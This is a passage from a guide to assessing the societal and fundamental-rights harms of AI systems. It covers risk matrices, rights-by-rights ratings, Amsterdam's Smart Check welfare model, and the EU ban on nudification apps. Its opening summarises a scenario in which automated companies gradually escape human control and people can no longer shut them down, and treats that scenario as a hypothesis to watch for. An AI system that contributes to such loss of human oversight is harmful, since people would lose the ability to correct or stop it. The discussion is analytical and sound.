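Critch and Russell tell a story that matches the third step. Companies automate management, then most other jobs. Those that keep human staff can't compete on price. The automated companies start trading mainly with one another. For years most people are better off, because goods are cheap and severance pay is generous. By the time the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

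*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption shared by this scenario and a related one, that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs explaining, since declining institutions might be unable to sustain the investment that AI requires. The progress of the past two years makes it easier to accept in the short run, but doesn't show what would happen in a society under that much stress.

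The fourth step is also open to doubt. People could keep legal ownership of the companies and the right to vote, and AI systems that served them faithfully could warn them and help them organise. Norway's government draws large revenues from oil and still answers to its voters, so a state doesn't automatically abandon people when it needs their taxes less. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and defenders of the argument can reply that competition between states would put pressure on even strong ones.

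Today's employment figures show that step three has not yet happened across the economy. They can't settle whether the argument is correct, because it concerns much more capable systems than most firms were using when researchers collected the data. The argument is best treated as a serious hypothesis whose early steps people can watch for.

When an organisation automates a decision, even in an ordinary deployment, it may remove someone whose cooperation used to act as a check. Before automation, a government needed many officials to raise hundreds of thousands of doubtful debts, and some might have objected or refused. Robodebt needed far fewer officials.

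### How much one product can answer for

The answer depends on how the harm adds up. Suppose the housing association's system reads 500 repair messages a week and uses an illustrative one watt-hour for each. That is 26 kilowatt-hours a year, or about one 19-billionth of the electricity data centres used in 2025. If the association stopped using the system, the total would fall by that amount, so its share is tiny and easy to calculate.

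The next table shows how the results change as the five employers adopt the shared model one at a time, while the rest keep making independent errors.

| Employers sharing the model | Chance that all five wrongly reject the applicant | Added by the latest to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | – |
| Two | 0.81% | 0.57 points |
| Three | 2.7% | 1.89 points |
| Four | 9% | 6.3 points |
| Five | 30% | 21 points |

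Splitting the increase equally would attribute about 6 percentage points to each employer. But once all five use the model, any one of them could cut the chance from 30% to 9% by dropping it, which suggests attributing 21 points to each. These shares add up to 105 points, more than three times the whole increase. Both methods are valid. An equal split is a fair way to divide a bill, but an assessor usually needs to know how much an employer's own decision could change, which the second figure measures.

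The example also shows why a small market share is a poor excuse. An employer with a fifth of the jobs can make most of the difference if it is the only one left that might reconsider applicants the others rejected. The opposite mistake is to attribute the entire harm to one product. Graduates' prospects, for instance, do not depend on a single firm's decision to buy a coding assistant.

An assessor can record the organisation's contribution in units that others can add up. A percentage of a national total is less useful because it will nearly always round to zero.

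| Harm | What one organisation can record | Who could add it up |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rejection | The vendor and model version, the share of applicants it rejects, and how many of those a person reviews | The vendor or a regulator |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Entry-level hires before and after, and the tasks AI took over | A statistics office |
| Sameness | The model used, and how much of its output goes out almost unchanged | A publisher or platform |
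| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours, or the number of requests if the provider won't disclose them | An energy agency |
| Lost bargaining power | Decisions that no longer need a person's agreement | An audit office or parliament |

It also helps to ask what would happen if every similar organisation did the same. If the answer is alarming, the assessor should record it and estimate how likely the others are to follow, because a practice that would be disastrous if widely adopted may be harmless in a single firm.

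These records achieve little unless someone collects them. Smuha looks to environmental law, which faced the same problem with pollution. It requires authorities to assess major projects before approving them and to let the public comment. A European agency publishes independent information on the state of the environment, and people can request official records or challenge certain decisions without showing that they suffered harm themselves. Smuha proposes similar arrangements for AI, but concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. Assessors could break it into parts they can count, such as how often officials overturn an automated decision. Kommerskollegium prefers better enforcement of existing EU laws to new legislation, and asks for better access to data. The authorities that receive fundamental rights assessments could start by comparing those from deployers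 of the same product.

Some monitoring has begun. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues work with the state's employment department to track AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. Claims are a good way to identify people who have lost jobs, but graduates who can't find work usually don't qualify for the insurance. If employers are adjusting to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, the state will also need hiring records.

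## How to rate a risk to an ethical value

An organisation can rarely deal with every possible harm at once, from groundless fraud investigations to fewer jobs for beginners. Rating the harms helps it decide which to tackle first and whether any is bad enough to stop the project. The usual method combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. This works better for risks like a pump failure, which happens at a known rate, than for harms like a loss of privacy that is certain from the first day.

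Suppose a city plans to check its 50,000 welfare recipients for fraud. Its system links each person's benefit, tax and housing records, much as SyRI did, and flags 2,000 people for investigation. In a trial, 60% of the flags were right, so the city expects to investigate 1,200 people who were flagged correctly and 800 who were flagged wrongly.

### Likelihood times severity

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. A typical example is the *Risk matrix* from VMIA, the public insurer of the Australian state of Victoria. Users rate likelihood from unlikely (1) to almost certain (4) and consequences from minor (1) to extreme (4), then multiply the two numbers. A score of 1 to 4 is a moderate risk, 6 to 8 is high, and anything above 9 is very high. Read literally, these bands leave out exactly 9, the score for a likely and major harm.

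The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the grid as a screening tool for deciding which problems need attention first. One grid can cover injuries, pollution and lost money, provided the assessor can express them all in common terms, such as cost.

Ethical values rarely meet that condition. The city would have to decide how many missed payments are as bad as one case of discrimination. It could put a price on both, but whoever chose the prices would be settling a moral question that nobody had discussed. People also disagree about how bad each harm is. A recipient may find a home visit humiliating, while the official who orders it considers it routine.

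Likelihood can also be hard to estimate. A manufacturer can estimate how often its pumps fail by running a thousand of them until they break, but the city has one trial of one system and no reliable figures on how often such systems discriminate. Other harms are certain. The city will search the records of 50,000 people as soon as it switches the system on. On VMIA's grid, these harms always get the top score for likelihood, so their ratings depend entirely on how bad the assessor thinks they are.

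### How a matrix can put risks in the wrong order

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can mislead even when people can measure both likelihood and severity. In the simplest matrix, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, medium if one is above it, and high if both are.

Risk A has a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35, so the grid rates it low. Risk B has a likelihood of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05, so the grid rates it medium. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.14 for A and 0.035 for B, which makes A four times as large.

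The example generalizes to other risks whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, as they do for both risks here. A risk with that total and a severity of s has a size of s × (0.75 − s). If s is between 0.25 and 0.5, the size is above 0.125, but both values are below the line, so the grid rates the risk low. If s is outside that range, the size is below 0.125, but one value is above the line, so the grid rates the risk medium. Among these risks, every one the grid rates low is therefore larger than every one it rates medium, so tossing a coin to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would be more accurate than using the grid.

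This can happen when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are severe, as is common. Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, lists it among Cox's findings. Cox also found that the categories are a poor guide to spending, and that two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. Talbot adds that a matrix leaves out time. If the city repeats its check every year for five years with the same results, it will open 4,000 groundless investigations instead of 800. The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* deals with this by tying likelihood to the working life of a system, such as five years.

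Cox's proof assumes that each risk has a true size. A loss of dignity may not have one, in which case nobody can prove that the matrix has ranked it correctly or incorrectly.

### Scale, scope, reversibility and probability

Human rights assessors divide severity into parts. Under the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe human rights impact*, an impact can be severe because of its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) or its irremediability (how hard it is to restore what people had). One of the three is enough. The Council of Europe uses the same parts in HUDERIA and adds probability. The city could describe its effect on privacy like this:

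| Factor | What the team judges | Privacy in the welfare check |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is, and who would suffer it most | Officials search the tax and housing records of people they have no reason to suspect |
| Scope | How many people it affects and for how long, including any build-up with similar systems | 50,000 people, for as long as the city keeps the linked files |
| Reversibility | How far people could return to their earlier position, and with how much effort | The city can delete the files, but officials have already seen them |
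| Probability | How likely the harm is | Certain |

The Council wants teams to consider vulnerable groups under each part of severity. A system may affect a small share of the population but nearly everyone in one group, and people with little money or support may find the same harm harder to undo.

HUDERIA has no fixed levels and no table for combining the four factors. Teams may use numbers, a matrix or written rules. The Council suggests that a method could consider grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many and, for democracy and the rule of law, widespread and lasting effects.

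The consultancy BSR used scope, scale, remediability and likelihood to assess Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share warning signs of child sexual exploitation. It rated scope on five levels, from "smallest" to "largest". BSR described its criteria as "reliant on professional judgment, rather than precise calculations". It rated the severity of each impact relative to Lantern's other impacts. Such a rating can show which problem to deal with first, but not whether the programme as a whole is acceptable, because some impact will rank as the most severe even if all of them are minor.

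### A separate rating for each right

In a May 2026 note for EU-funded researchers, Mantelero sets out a stricter method. Researchers rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, without converting the levels to numbers or averaging them, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The level depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it is and how hard it is to undo.

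Mantelero had already tried a method with the same four factors and four levels on real systems in Catalonia. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, define the levels as follows:

| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few of the people identified | Minor | No real problem, such as time spent correcting records |
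| Medium | May occur | Some of them | Significant | A few difficulties, such as extra costs or stress |
| High | High probability | Most of them | Serious | Serious difficulties, such as financial loss or worse health |
| Very high | Very likely | Almost all of them | Serious or even irreversible | People cannot overcome it, as with lasting illness or death |

The team combines these factors in three steps:

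1. Probability and exposure give the likelihood.
2. Gravity and effort give the severity.
3. Likelihood and severity give the overall rating for that right.

Each step uses a grid with four levels on each side. Mantelero and colleagues chose four partly because an even number leaves raters no middle option to hide in. They also point out that risk assessors use many different matrices, so a team should publish the one it chose. Suppose the city uses this grid, invented for the example, at all three steps:

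| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | High | High | Very high | Very high |

Its ratings come out like this:

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
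| Privacy | Very high | Very high | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | **High** |
| Equal treatment | Very high | Very high | Very high | High | High | High | **Very high** |
| Access to benefits | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |
| Expression | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | **Low** |

The city will certainly search everyone's records, so both parts of likelihood are very high for privacy. For equal treatment, people born abroad made up a fifth of recipients in the trial but 480 of the 800 people wrongly flagged. All 10,000 of them therefore face a 4.8% chance of a groundless investigation, compared with 0.8% for other recipients.

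For access to benefits, the city counted the 2,000 people it would investigate. Of these, 40% would be innocent, and some would miss a deadline for sending documents and go without a payment until the city restored it. For expression, a few recipients might stop criticising the welfare office to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

The rating depends heavily on whom the city counts. If it had measured access to benefits against all 50,000 recipients, the 800 would have been only 1.6%, so exposure and the overall rating would both have been low. Mantelero and colleagues say that exposure should refer to people potentially exposed to the system, not to the whole population, but both of the city's counts fit that description.

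If the city codes the levels from 1 to 4, its four ratings average 2.5, which is halfway between medium and high, even though one of them is very high. The city could reduce the average to 1.75 by adding four rights that the system hardly affects. Mantelero and colleagues reject such averages because a small effect on one right does not compensate anyone for a large effect on another. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, also argues for ordered levels instead of numbers, and criticises Canada's points score for diluting rights. An average also assumes that the step from low to medium is as big as the step from high to very high, which the definitions don't establish.

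Readers who compare assessments should check whether each one counts the number of people affected as part of severity or likelihood. HUDERIA counts it as part of severity, whereas the Catalan method counts the share of people exposed as part of likelihood. "High severity" therefore doesn't mean the same thing in both.

### What changes when the system becomes more accurate

Suppose the vendor improves the system so that 90% of flags are right. The city still investigates 2,000 people, but only 200 of them without good reason.

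| Right | At 60% | At 90% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | High | High | The city still links the records of all 50,000 people |
| Equal treatment | Very high | Very high | If errors fall equally for everyone, people born abroad are still six times as likely to face a groundless investigation (1.2% against 0.2%) |
| Access to benefits | Medium | Low | Innocent people fall from 40% to 10% of those investigated, so exposure drops from medium to low |
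| Expression | Low | Low | Recipients' reasons for keeping quiet have not changed |

The average falls to 2.25. A city that approves any project with an average below 2.5 would now approve this one, even though its two most serious ratings have not changed.

The ratings also stay the same even though 360 fewer people born abroad would face a groundless investigation. Four levels are too coarse to show this improvement, so the city should publish the numbers beside the ratings. The gap between the groups could grow as accuracy improves. If 180 of the remaining 200 errors involved people born abroad, that group would be 36 times as likely as others to face a groundless investigation.

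The grid also affects the result. If the city always took the higher of the two levels, the rating for privacy would be very high from the start, and the improvement in accuracy would not change any rating. Rating rights separately stops a mild effect on one from hiding a severe effect on another, but it doesn't fix the faults that Cox found in matrices.

### Can a threat to a right be a risk?

Some lawyers object to rating risks to rights at all. In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos contrast a binary view, in which an action either violates a right or doesn't, with a harm-based view, which considers how likely and how severe the harm is.

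Supporters of the binary view see a right as a limit on what others may do to someone for the sake of benefits elsewhere. On this view, recovering €3 million from the 1,200 people the city was right to investigate does not justify investigating a woman because she was born abroad. Once officials have rated the harm to her as "medium", they may be tempted to weigh the money against it.

Several human rights bodies take similar positions. ENNHRI (2025), a network of European national human rights institutions, says a fundamental rights assessment should aim mainly to prevent violations and should base its benchmarks on human rights standards. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Phase 3*, a guide to analysing impacts, allows assessors to note good effects but says these should not distract from the harms. *The FRIA in EU AI Act* argues that the EU's duty covers interferences with rights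 as well as measurable damage. On that reading, searching an innocent person's records counts even if the person loses no money.

Ordinary risk scales can conflict by design with rights that nobody may ever violate. The New Zealand Government advises that a risk with the lowest likelihood must be acceptable even if it has the worst impact, since otherwise an organisation could never do anything that might go badly wrong. This advice is sensible for information systems that might lose data, but when applied to such a right, it makes a violation an acceptable risk whenever its likelihood is rated lowest.

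Defenders of risk ratings reply that the law already allows most rights to be weighed against other interests. AWO (2023), in a legal opinion on the draft AI Act, described the goal as keeping risks to fundamental rights at a "socially acceptable (low) level". The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Courts allow governments to interfere with privacy if the interference is lawful, has a good reason and is proportionate. The judges in the SyRI case accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion. No city can promise that it will never violate a right, whether it uses software or caseworkers.

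The reply holds for most rights, but proportionality requires more than weighing benefits against harms. A court also asks whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim. If the city could find nearly all the same fraud by comparing declared income with tax records, it would struggle to justify linking housing records too, however much money the extra link saved. Some protections can't be weighed against benefits at all. No benefit can justify torture, and EU law has no general proportionality defence for direct racial discrimination. It does let an organisation justify a neutral rule that affects one group more, if the rule is proportionate.

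Mantelero and colleagues offer a workable compromise in which the team first rates the effect on each right without considering benefits, and only then applies a balancing test between competing interests. In one of the Catalan cases, a platform for analysing students' learning, the team accepted some effect on privacy because of the benefit to the right to education. The balancing test gives a reason for accepting a harm but doesn't change its rating, so anyone who disagrees can see the harm they are being asked to accept.

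The compromise still depends on what the team weighs against the value at risk. Saving money is not a fundamental right. The city might argue that fraud takes money from people who need it, but it should then show that the savings will reach those people.

### Setting a limit in advance

Some risks should stop a project, and an organisation can set that limit most credibly before it sees its own results. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA includes two tests in its early sorting: whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and whether the use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Keeping the tests separate prevents large benefits from excusing an incompatible use.

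*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for developers of the most advanced models. It defines intolerable risks broadly, as risks of severe harm to public safety and human rights, of inequality and economic loss, and of unwelcome changes to values and social norms. The first draft had categories only for malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After workshops and new policy drafts, Raman and colleagues added harms such as large-scale discrimination, because they came to think that the most probable serious harm would come from the cumulative effect of systems in critical areas of life.

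They leave the exact limits to others, and a city could not use a threshold written for a model's ability to help build weapons. But it could follow their advice to compare a risk with a suitable base case. Suppose caseworkers now choose 2,000 people a year to investigate and are wrong about half of them. The system would reduce groundless investigations from 1,000 to 800, which counts in its favour. But it would also search everyone's records, which caseworkers have never done, so that harm would be entirely new.

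Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. The city might decide that no group may face groundless investigations at more than 1.5 times the rate of others. Because a trial gives only an estimate of this ratio, the city could require a trial result below 1.25. The system, with a ratio of six, would fail at either level of accuracy.

No formula produces the figure of 1.5, so the city would have to defend it much as it defends a speed limit, by explaining what the limit would prevent and what the city would give up under a stricter one. Raman and colleagues want a range of stakeholders, who here would include welfare recipients, to deliberate on thresholds. They prefer "good, not perfect" limits that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. A city that waits for a perfect figure will probably end up accepting whatever its system achieves.

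### When raters disagree

Raters can assign different levels to the same facts. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they had incomplete information.

Vague definitions add to the problem. In the Catalan method, a "serious" harm has high gravity, and one that is "serious or even irreversible" has very high gravity, so a serious but reversible harm fits both. "High probability" and "very likely" are also hard to tell apart. Small differences in wording can change the result. If one of the city's raters calls a missed payment "serious" and another calls it "significant", the first rater's overall rating for access to benefits is high and the second's is medium.

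Mantelero and colleagues rate gravity using court decisions on fundamental rights, in which courts consider how intense an interference was, how long it lasted and what consequences it had. That gives lawyers a firmer basis for their ratings, but caseworkers and recipients may not know the cases. The Danish Institute for Human Rights wants assessors to judge severity from the standpoint of the people who experience the harm. The city could start by interviewing people it has wrongly investigated.

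Mixed teams also help. In its entry for an international privacy award, *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the Catalan Data Protection Authority recommends combining expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management. In the Catalan trials, an organisation's own expert drafted the assessment, a specialist in the method questioned it, experts from all the participating organisations discussed it, and the organisation's experts gave it a final review. Experienced people could finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. Because the raters conferred, the trials don't show whether teams working separately would have agreed.

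A regulator comparing hundreds of incidents can use ratings that only put them in order of severity. Vei and colleagues built an index that measures how incidents of each type of harm are concentrated across severity levels, without assuming that the levels are equally far apart. Political and physical harms ranked highest, and the rankings stayed stable when the team added errors to the ratings. The index is less useful to a city with one system, because the city needs to know how bad that system's effects are.

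The city would learn more if its raters wrote down their levels and reasons separately before they met. If the raters disagree about how many people will miss a payment, the city can collect more data. If they disagree about what "serious" means, it can rewrite the definition with examples. Disagreements about values will remain. If officials rate a groundless home visit as low and recipients rate it as very high, a compromise of "medium" would reflect neither group's view. The city should publish both ratings, say who gave each one, and plan for the higher one until it has a good reason not to.

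## How to choose a response: redesign, restrict or do not deploy

A rating shows an organisation which harms are worst, but not what to do about them. The city with the fraud check could link fewer records, offer flagged people a quick appeal, look for something other than fraud, or drop the system. A response works best if it changes the cause of the harm.

| What changes | Example | What may remain |
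|---|---|---|
| The purpose | A city looks for people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied, instead of looking for fraud | It still processes personal records |
| The objective | The maker of the health algorithm has it predict illness as well as cost | Gaps in the records on illness |
| The setting | The housing association replaces free-text messages with a short form asking what is broken | Some tenants never report repairs |
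| Who may use it | Character.AI closes open-ended chats to under-18s | Adults can still become dependent |
| Remedies | A tenant can have staff reconsider the queue within two days | Some tenants won't know they can ask |
| Whether to deploy | Amsterdam drops a welfare model | The faults of the old process |

It makes sense to look for a redesign first, because changing a system's purpose, objective or setting can remove a cause of the harm. Limiting who may use the system only reduces the number of people it can harm, and remedies usually arrive after the damage. But if people have good reason to object to the purpose itself, a new objective or an age limit will not meet their objection, and the organisation has to change the purpose or give up the system.

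### Accuracy, warnings and human review

A more accurate model helps when errors cause the harm, as they did in Arkansas. Greater accuracy does not address other objections, and it makes an app that fakes nude pictures more harmful.

Warnings help people who can act on them. Someone who knows that a voicemail transcript may contain mistakes can play the recording. But a warning doesn't help a tenant who can't join a different repair queue, and an app that fakes pictures shows its warning to the user, not to the woman in the picture.

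Human review works best on mistakes that show up in a single file, such as a wrong income figure. A reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice that the system sends too many women for review. Amsterdam had all three kinds of safeguard when it tested a model on welfare applicants, and it still dropped the model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers review each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications. It forecast that this would spare up to 125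 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

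The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. In March 2022 it told the city to stop. The project's page on openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections:

- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory.
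- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers partly met the first objection by removing age and some other variables. They could not meet the second, because the council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so even a perfect model would score 97 honest people for every three dishonest ones it found. The third objection was for politicians to decide.

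The city then had to choose a definition of fairness for the model. It decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, so that no group would bear more than its share of groundless investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. But a smaller share of the flags was wrong for people without Dutch nationality (33.3%) than for those with it (39.6%).

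To correct the bias, the team reweighted the training data. For past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This made the model less likely to link the characteristics of non-Western applicants with faulty applications.

| | Nationality | Sex |
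|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged; non-Western nearly twice as likely as Western | Men 14% more likely |
| After reweighting | Gap almost closed | No correction attempted; men still more likely |
| Pilot | Dutch applicants more likely | Women 22% more likely |

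Even before the pilot, reweighting had widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model less fair to full-time parents. But the model now met the city's chosen standard on nationality and did 20% better than caseworkers in internal tests, so in 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications.

In the pilot, the model flagged more people instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports traces the extra flags to the cut-off. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have prevented the extra flags, but nobody has a good explanation for why the bias changed direction.

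The city gives a more favorable account of the model on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of improvement is weakly supported, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and the city had no current results to compare it with. The city's description of the bias analysis as inconclusive is better supported, since a 22% gap in a pilot of this size could be partly due to chance. Lighthouse's figures are also limited, because the city ran the analyses for Lighthouse, to protect applicants' data, and could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

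### What each side concluded

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The elected city council agreed the following April. By then the project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought more work would not help. He had warned that balancing the results by nationality could still leave, for example, migrant women worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also told the city that it had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk.

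Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy because stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city itself had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this.

The alderman's decision was reasonable, because the pilot had produced no clear benefit to justify the risk. But it did not address any bias among the city's caseworkers. The city promised a report on that bias, and by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

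### Catching a bad idea before building it

Some of Smart Check's weaknesses were visible before anyone wrote code. Its training data came from past investigations, which might have been biased, and the city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective.

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, offer a way to look for such weaknesses early. A *mismatch* is a gap between how well a model can realistically perform and how well it must perform to be useful and safe. Moderately accurate transcription is enough for voicemail but not for court records. They studied 774 cases (261 of harm, 449 from industry and 64 widely used applications) and made seven charts that plot a task's demands against factors such as data quality. Developers with a risky idea can use the charts to look for a safer version. Some developers of tools for child welfare agencies,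 for instance, moved from predicting maltreatment to lower-risk preventive systems after critics pointed out how serious errors could be.

The researchers tried the charts on six case studies they chose themselves, so it isn't known whether a team under pressure to deliver would act on them. The method is also meant to find inadequate performance, so it would be less useful for a system like SyRI, which people could object to however well the model performed.

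### Why organisations stop

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. They drew six kinds of reason from published work: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, limited resources and legal concerns. They then applied them to two sets of cases.

The first set came from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 involved a system that its owner had abandoned, and ethical concerns were a factor in 81 of those (89%). The second came from a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three of these 17 cases (18%), and development problems in 14.

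Neither percentage describes AI projects in general, because the repository collects scandals, 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use, and the survey was small and recruited participants through professional networks. Still, the contrast suggests that ethical objections matter most once the public can see a system, and that projects more often end for practical reasons before release. Someone who wants to stop a harmful project early may therefore find it useful to point out its costs too. When Stanford withdrew its language model Alpaca, which critics had accused of spreading misinformation, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it.

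Most of the practitioners had no set process for deciding whether to build at all, and Chappidi and Singh found that very few published toolkits present "do not build" as an option. Abandoned systems are also sometimes revived. Malta, for example, stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. An organisation that drops a system should write down what would have to change to justify reviving it.

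### When the law forbids a product

An app that turns a photograph of a real person into a nude picture without their consent harms people by doing what its maker intended. Redesigning it to remove the harm would mean making a different product. Remedies after the fact are weak because a victim can't delete every copy that others have saved.

The European Commission did not include a ban on AI nudification apps when it proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, causing an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Parliament added the ban, mainly at the urging of the Renew Europe group, in an amendment described in Creatives Unite's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Ease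 AI Red Tape*. Negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May. Two weeks later, the Commission's review of the Act also found a possible gap, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that postponed the fundamental rights assessment, bars providers from marketing a system intended to make child sexual abuse material, or to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bars them from marketing a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as filters and ways to detect abuse. A deployer breaks these rules only by using a system to make such material.

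The law therefore forbids the dedicated app but lets a general image generator stay on sale if its provider makes it safe enough. Legislators accept that the ban limits free expression and business but consider it proportionate because it doesn't cover cartoons, artistic nudes that don't realistically depict an identifiable person, or images made with consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. What counts as an adequate safeguard is less clear, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

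### The cost of refusing

Deciding not to deploy a system means losing any good it would have done. By its own forecast, Amsterdam gave up €2.4 million a year and the chance to keep 125 people out of debt collection. But the city made that forecast before the pilot, and a model that flags more people without being more accurate would probably not have delivered those benefits. The money already spent was a more certain loss. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, asked whether it could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

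A company may also argue that if it refuses, a rival will sell the product anyway. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone came under Estonian law. Eighty-one members of the Parliament had already warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

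One afternoon is too short a time to judge a ban, but the figures show why a single firm's withdrawal may protect few people. Authorities can do more by blocking the ways users get these apps. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps off their services, since app stores are often the main way users get them.

The argument about rivals is weaker when a company's own product would make the harm easier. Grok made image tools available to everyone on a large social network, so limiting it there mattered even though other sites still offered similar tools. The argument doesn't apply to Amsterdam, because nobody else screens the city's welfare applications.

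### Who should decide

A provider that profits from a system while others bear the harm has a reason to judge the risk acceptable. The provider can safely refuse a project on its own, but someone else should also have to approve any project that goes ahead.

When the harm falls on one identifiable person, that person can decide whether to accept it. The EU's rule on intimate images works this way, requiring consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). A city cannot collect such consent from everyone who may one day apply for welfare, so representatives have to speak for them.

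Deciding how much power those representatives should have is harder. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have backed Smart Check. A veto for one group can block a system that would help others, including applicants whom caseworkers treat unfairly. But if officials may ignore the representatives' advice, the people who bear the risk have little protection. A workable compromise is to let an objection from affected people halt a project until an elected body, or a regulator for a private company, publicly overrules it and gives reasons.

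Amsterdam had most of what this requires but used it in the wrong order. The Participation Council objected in March 2022. The elected city council heard about the project a year later, in the month the pilot was due to begin, and nobody asked it to vote on whether to go ahead.

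## How to monitor for harm and judge whether an assessment worked

Amsterdam ran a pilot of Smart Check, counted the people the model wrongly flagged, and found that its bias had changed direction. A system in full use needs the same kind of checking for as long as it runs, because the software, the staff who use it and the people it affects all change. Monitoring also tests the assessment by showing whether the predicted harms were the ones that occurred.

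### What each kind of monitoring misses

| Source | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that people notice and can trace to the organisation | Harm to people who don't know about the system or can't easily complain |
| Incident reports | Sudden events with an identifiable victim | Harm that is slow, or small for each person |
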